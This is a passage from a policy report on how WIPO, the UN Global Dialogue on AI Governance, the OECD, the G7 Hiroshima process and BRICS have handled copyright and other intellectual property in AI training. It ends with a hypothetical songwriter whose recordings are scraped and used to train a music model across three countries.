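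UN employees cannot sit on the Panel, so WIPO could not nominate one of its own economists or lawyers. The Panel may consult outside experts informally. It could still be useful to WIPO, because negotiators in WIPO's copyright committee might argue more productively if they had an independent assessment of, for example, how often models reproduce works from their training data.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups. It lasts up to two days, alternates between Geneva and New York, and has no power to make rules. The resolution lists seven themes for it:

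- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in countries' capacity to build and use AI
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- the interoperability of different approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

None of the themes mentions IP, and the words "copyright" and "patent" do not appear in the resolution. However, the list is open-ended, and a delegation could raise musicians' incomes under cultural implications or the disclosure of training data under transparency.

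The theme closest to IP is openness, which seems more likely to produce calls for sharing than for stronger rights. But sharing can depend on IP rights. Programmers who release code under an open-source license rely on copyright to enforce its conditions, such as a requirement that anyone who distributes a modified version share it on the same terms.

The resolution doesn't mention WIPO either, but we can infer little from this, because it also leaves out UNESCO and mentions ITU only because the first Dialogue was to meet alongside ITU's AI for Good summit. The UN General Assembly encouraged all specialized agencies, within their mandates, to consider the work of the Panel and the Dialogue when they help countries build AI capacity. This could affect WIPO's training programs, but it gives WIPO no task on IP rules.

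### WIPO at the first Global Dialogue

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, more than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. The Panel presented its report on the opening day. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, concluded from the report that governments need to move from checking a fixed model to supervising systems whose behavior changes over time.

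Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reports that the organizers planned four thematic discussions. WIPO helped to facilitate the one on safe AI and interoperability, which opened the second day. Its statement appears in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an unofficial transcript produced by speech recognition software. The host announced two other UN bodies as facilitators, the UN's computing center and its disaster risk office. But the transcript labels the first speaker, whom it does not name, as WIPO's facilitator, and the speaker referred to what "we" have been doing at WIPO for decades, so the attribution is fairly safe.

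WIPO's speaker compared AI governance to electricity. Countries use different plugs and voltages, but travelers can still charge their laptops because engineers have developed adapters and common standards. The speaker expected countries to keep different AI laws and called harmonization "neither realistic nor entirely necessary", but considered interoperability essential because without it rules become fragmented and more expensive to follow. The speaker presented the AIII as WIPO's contribution.

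The remark is notable because WIPO's founding convention lists the harmonization of national laws among its functions. The speaker was talking about AI governance in general and did not renounce that function. But the remark fits WIPO's experience, since its members spent years negotiating a treaty to harmonize the main requirements for patents, and the talks stalled in 2006. Gill took a similar view at the same session, calling for "practical bridges" between different approaches and arguing against a single model.

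The comparison with plugs works less well for copyright. An adapter is useful when everyone agrees that the laptop should get power, but governments disagree about whether AI developers need permission to train on copyrighted work. Suppose a Brazilian newspaper attaches a machine-readable notice to its articles that forbids AI training. Good technical standards can ensure that software used by a developer in Singapore reads the notice correctly, but they cannot make the developer obey it if Singapore's law allows the training.

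Gill described a related danger he called regulatory arbitrage, in which developers may move their activities to places with weaker oversight. He did not apply this to copyright, but a company could train its model in the country with the widest copyright exception and then sell the service everywhere. An interoperable system of labels would not prevent this. Governments would have to agree on a minimum rule or apply their own rules to models trained abroad.

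Two sets of rules can be hard to match even when their aims are similar. Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys told the session that his company had tried to use AI to match the requirements of different laws and standards, but had trouble with words such as "transparency". He said that in an ISO standard this means that a model must be explainable, while under the EU's AI Act it means that a company must have sufficient evidence and system logs. He concluded that the matching has to happen two or three levels down, between individual controls. WIPO's experts may run into the same problem with terms such as "AI-generated" or "opt-out".

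Costa Rica's co-chair proposed advancing several things before the next Dialogue, including shared terminology, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation and common ways to report incidents. Some of this could help authors, particularly if the documentation covered training data. But she did not mention copyright, and neither did WIPO's speaker, despite promoting the AIII.

The Dialogue's overall co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, later published a summary. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital technologies office (UN ODET), lists the four areas in which they saw views converging: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. IP is not among them. The last area includes support for "inclusive and interoperable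 approaches". Interoperability is WIPO's preferred method, but it was already one of the seven themes, so its inclusion can hardly be credited to WIPO.

### Why IP is missing from the agenda

One explanation is that states see no need to discuss IP in New York because WIPO already handles it in Geneva. The advisory body's remark that WIPO was considering copyright supports this, and duplicating the work of WIPO's committees would be wasteful.

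But other subjects made the list of themes even though they have their own UN bodies. Human rights has a UN office and a council, culture has UNESCO, and technical standards have ITU. The advisory body's data framework also counts against this explanation, because in it the body suggested that UNCITRAL start work on training data and gave WIPO only a supporting role.

Disagreement among states partly explains why IP is missing. A summary of converging views leaves out subjects on which delegations are far apart, so IP may have been raised even though it is not among the four areas. Disagreement explains its absence from the list of themes less well. States also disagree sharply about human rights, which are on the list, and putting a subject on the agenda of a meeting that cannot make rules does not commit them to anything. In 2024 they agreed on a line about IP by keeping it vague, and they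 could have done the same in 2025.

Low priority is probably the larger part of the explanation. IP ranked behind many other risks in the expert poll and was not among the main concerns of the UN entities. Neither survey asked governments directly, so this evidence is indirect, but it matches the attention the Dialogue gave to computing power, skills and basic access. A minister whose country has no large data center may reasonably worry more about that than about authors' royalties.

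These explanations can also reinforce one another. A government that opposes new rules on training data has good reason to say that the subject belongs at WIPO, where a proposal can be delayed for years while members seek consensus. Outside observers would then be unable to tell whether the government was respecting WIPO's mandate or avoiding the subject.

The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, gives states another chance to bring IP into the discussion. Under resolution 79/325, its co-chairs will consult governments to reach "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. The results will feed into the General Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact in the session that starts in September 2027, when states may also decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue.

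## What have the OECD and the G7 done on IP and AI, and where does that leave WIPO?

The OECD has 38 member countries, and the G7 has seven plus the European Union. Most of these countries are rich, while WIPO's members include countries at every income level. On AI, the OECD and the G7 work mainly through non-binding texts, which governments can agree on much faster than a WIPO treaty.

### The OECD AI Principles

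In 2019 OECD governments adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, usually known as the OECD AI Principles. They revised it in May 2024, when it had 47 adherents, including the EU. The Principles have no legal force, but the OECD expects adherents to do their best to follow them.

The OECD (2024) announced that the revision of its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) would "more directly" address IP rights, among other issues. The current text mentions these rights twice. The preamble lists IP among the legal frameworks that are already relevant to AI, and adds that some of these frameworks may need reassessment. Under the accountability principle, organizations that build or operate AI should manage its risks, including risks to "labour and intellectual property rights". The principle does not specify how, so a company might buy licenses for its training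 data or rely on a legal opinion that it needs none.

Two passages in the OECD's AI principles that don't mention IP could be more useful to authors. The accountability principle asks organizations to keep datasets traceable so they can answer inquiries. The transparency principle calls for plain information about data sources, "where feasible and useful", to help people understand a system's output. That purpose fits a rejected loan applicant better than a novelist who wants to know whether a developer copied her books.

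### The report on scraped data

In February 2025 the OECD examined copyright in more detail in *Intellectual property issues in artificial intelligence trained on scraped data*, a report on how developers collect training data. The report came out of joint work with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments that cooperates with the OECD.

The report defines data scraping broadly, as using automated methods to collect information from websites, databases or social media platforms that someone else runs. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, it describes three typical features: the process is mostly automated, it can handle huge amounts of data, and the scraper often doesn't coordinate with whoever hosts the data. A program that copies lyrics from thousands of fan sites overnight fits this description, but a developer's download of the same lyrics under a contract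 with a music publisher usually would not.

Scraping can affect many rights besides copyright. The summary in the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and intellectual property* lists database rights, trademarks, trade secrets, publicity rights (which let people control commercial use of their name or likeness) and moral rights (such as an author's right to be credited). National laws on these rights differ, and many predate modern AI. For example, the EU has a special right that protects investment in a database and the United States has no equivalent, so copying a catalog could be unlawful in the EU but lawful in the United States.

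These disputes are harder because they involve many parties. A non-profit group may scrape the web and give the collection away, a university may use it for research, and a company may train a commercial model on it. Large platforms can be both scrapers and targets. An author may therefore have trouble working out whom to sue. By March 2025, dozens of lawsuits in the United States included IP claims over scraping, according to the National Law Review's *OECD Report on Data Scraping and AI* (2025).

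The report's main proposal is a voluntary code of conduct. It could set general rules for everyone and specific ones for companies that compile data and companies that train AI on it. Signatories might have to document their sources and build safeguards into their products, and a public registry could help outsiders monitor compliance.

The OECD also proposes standard technical tools, including opt-out signals, access controls and direct payment systems. Many websites forbid scraping in their terms of service but don't set up their robots.txt file to match, so a crawler that follows the file may copy pages that the terms put off limits. Better tools would fix this mismatch, but a crawler can still ignore robots.txt because compliance is voluntary.

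Standard contract terms would make licensing cheaper. A small archive and an AI developer could start from a template agreement and change the price or the permitted uses, and non-profit research could have a different template from commercial training. The report also recommends educating rights holders about their protections and users about prompts likely to get around an AI model's safeguards.

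These voluntary measures could begin before governments settle whether training requires permission. The OECD accepts that some countries may want to change their IP laws in the long run, but presents the measures as a way to deal with immediate problems. However, careful companies are the most likely to sign a code, while the scrapers that authors complain about most can decline to sign. Later in the year, the OECD (2025) published a classification of the ways developers obtain training data, for use in policy discussions on privacy and data governance.

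### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The G7 began its own work on generative AI in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, and called it the Hiroshima AI Process. That October, the G7 published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which lists 11 voluntary actions for developers.

Action 11, on personal data and IP, encourages developers to adopt "appropriate safeguards" to respect privacy and IP rights, including those in copyright-protected content. It does not define these safeguards or mention payment. It also calls for developers to comply with applicable law, which they are already required to do.

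Other parts of the code protect the developers' own IP. Under Action 4, companies should share information about incidents and risks while safeguarding IP rights. Action 6 recommends that they guard unreleased model weights as closely as their most valuable trade secrets. This makes sense for security, since a thief could misuse a stolen model. Still, the code is more specific about how companies should protect their models than about how they should treat the authors whose work the models were trained on.

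Under Action 7, developers should use watermarks or similar tools that show which model or service produced a piece of content. These can help a listener recognize an AI-generated song, but they don't show whose songs the developer used for training.

### What companies disclose

The G7 asked the OECD to develop a way of monitoring the code, and the OECD launched a reporting framework in February 2025. The original version has 39 questions, one of which is about how organizations protect IP, "including copyright-protected content".

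By the end of November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports from about 44 organizations. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have each reported twice. The list also includes the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea, so the total is a poor measure of how many leading developers take part. The original rules accepted reports only from organizations based in countries that belonged to the OECD or GPAI or had adhered to the AI Principles, which left out Chinese developers.

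The first reports varied greatly on IP. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says that the company filters out websites it has identified as hosting pirated content and respects opt-outs made through robots.txt. A site can opt out of training and still appear in OpenAI's search results. The company also removes duplicates from its training data, which makes a model less likely to memorize a text, and trains its models to refuse requests to recite copyrighted material. The report's answer on IP doesn't mention licenses or payments, although OpenAI had by then signed deals with several news publishers.

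By contrast, Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question in one sentence, which refers readers to the company's transparency website and a technical document on one of its models. These answers describe both companies' practice in early 2025, and both filed new reports in October 2026.

The OECD does not check whether the reports are true. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined the first 24 and found them hard to compare because their formats differed. They ran from 9 to 60 pages, and a third relied heavily on links to other documents. An author could use a report to learn what a company promises about opt-outs, and perhaps to embarrass the company if it broke the promise, but not to find out whether it had trained on her work.

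The OECD (2026) launched a second version on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. More than 50 organizations promised to use it, but at the end of November the list of published reports did not yet include one of the best known, the French developer Mistral AI. The main changes make the form easier for small firms, separate the questions for developers from those for companies that only use AI, and take account of AI agents. None of the announced changes concerns copyright or payment.

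### The BRICS alternative

The leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, China, India and Indonesia, used stronger language in their July 2025 statement on AI governance. They said that copyright protection against unauthorized AI use "must be in place to prevent exploitative data extraction", allowing for "fair remuneration mechanisms". They also called for transparency about what goes into AI models and what comes out.

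The statement goes further than the Hiroshima code by mentioning payment, but it is not binding either and has no reporting system. The word "unauthorized" also leaves a large gap, since a government with a wide exception for AI training could argue that its law already authorizes the use. In the same passage, BRICS leaders also call for a balance between IP and the public interest, including international technology transfer, and in the next they support open-source AI. A country that wants royalties for its musicians may also want its start-ups to get foreign technology cheaply.

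BRICS leaders want the UN at the center of AI governance and warn against duplicated efforts. Their statement mentions UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics but not WIPO, even in the passage on IP. The demand for payment still reached WIPO five months later, when Indonesia proposed its binding instrument on digital royalties in the copyright committee. The mixed reactions suggest that a general line about fair remuneration is much easier to support than a specific obligation.

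### WIPO's absence from this work

There is no sign that WIPO helped write the AI Principles, the scraped-data report or the Hiroshima code. The OECD's account of the scraped-data report credits its own working party on AI governance, GPAI's IP project and a few outside contributors. The background note to the AI Principles lists UNESCO, the EU and the Council of Europe, but not WIPO, as examples of bodies whose AI work the OECD should take into account. WIPO's staff may have commented informally, but the documents don't credit them.

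WIPO's absence matters because these texts influence countries that had no part in writing them. Action 11's phrase about "appropriate safeguards" for IP, "including copyright-protected content", appeared in nearly the same form in the UN General Assembly's resolution on AI five months later. The Hiroshima code is the likely source, since the United States, a G7 member, led the drafting of the resolution. According to Bogen and colleagues, 57 countries have joined a group that supports the Hiroshima process.

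Japan is promoting these texts. At the Global Dialogue in July 2026, its adviser Yoichi Iida offered them as common foundations and said that Japan had based its own AI law on the OECD Principles. According to the United Nations transcript, he also said that a comparison of the Hiroshima framework with the one used by ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, had found many more similarities than gaps. If more governments adapt their rules to the Hiroshima text, that text's vague wording on copyright may become the usual starting point for WIPO's members.

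WIPO can still host treaty talks, and G7 governments are among its members, but the OECD and G7 work gives them an alternative. A government that dislikes the direction of a WIPO debate can point to its support for the Hiroshima code as evidence that it is already acting on copyright.

### A songwriter and three countries

Suppose a songwriter in Bogotá owns both her songs and her recordings of them, and posts the recordings on her website. A data company in Germany scrapes them along with millions of others. A developer in Singapore buys the collection, trains a music generator on it and sells subscriptions in Canada.

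The OECD's proposals could help her at the first two steps. If the German company had joined a code of conduct, it might have recorded where the songs came from and passed that on. She could have used a standard opt-out tool to tell both companies that she refused. If she was willing to license her work, standard contract terms could have saved her legal fees, and she could have received the money through a payment system. But both companies would be free to stay out of the code, ignore her opt-out and never offer her a contract.

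The Hiroshima code would encourage the developer in Singapore to respect the songwriter's copyright. The developer might publicly report that its own crawlers obey robots.txt, but this would help her little, because the German company did the crawling and a robots.txt file isn't copied along with the songs. A listener in Toronto could learn from a watermark which model generated a track, but not that the songwriter's recordings were in the training data.

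The technical tools WIPO's AIII is examining are better suited to this problem. An audio fingerprint could let the developer recognize her recording even after the file had lost its label, and a shared identifier could link it to her as the owner. Tracing tools might estimate how much her songs influenced a particular output. She could use these tools to gather evidence or calculate a fee, but the AIII cannot require the developer to use them or pay her.

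Whether anyone has to ask or pay her depends on the law in each country. In Germany, it would depend largely on whether she had opted out in a machine-readable form. Singapore's law allows copying for computational analysis if the developer has lawful access to the works, so she might have to argue that the access was unlawful because the German company had ignored her refusal. In Canada, she could have a claim if the generator produced a song that copied a substantial part of hers, but probably not if it only imitated her style.

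The Berne Convention helps her to some extent. All four countries belong to it, so Germany, Singapore and Canada must generally give her the same protection as their own songwriters. It also limits the exceptions they may make, but it doesn't state whether AI training falls within those limits.

AIPPI, an international association of IP professionals, collected 39 reports on copyright and AI, mostly from its national groups. Henry (2025), in *Summary Report on “Copyright and AI” (SQ 295)*, found that a clear majority wanted harmonized rules on AI training, partly because developers can otherwise train in whichever country suits them best. The groups agreed less on what the rules should be. Most thought developers should in principle need permission unless an exception applied, but a slight majority also favored an opt-out system, in which an owner's silence counts as consent.

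The choice of rule could decide whether the songwriter gets paid. If she had never heard of opt-outs, a rule requiring permission would still force the developer to ask her, while an opt-out rule would let it use her songs for free. Colombia could propose either rule in WIPO's copyright committee, but it would need the support of countries whose developers benefit from the current differences between national rules.
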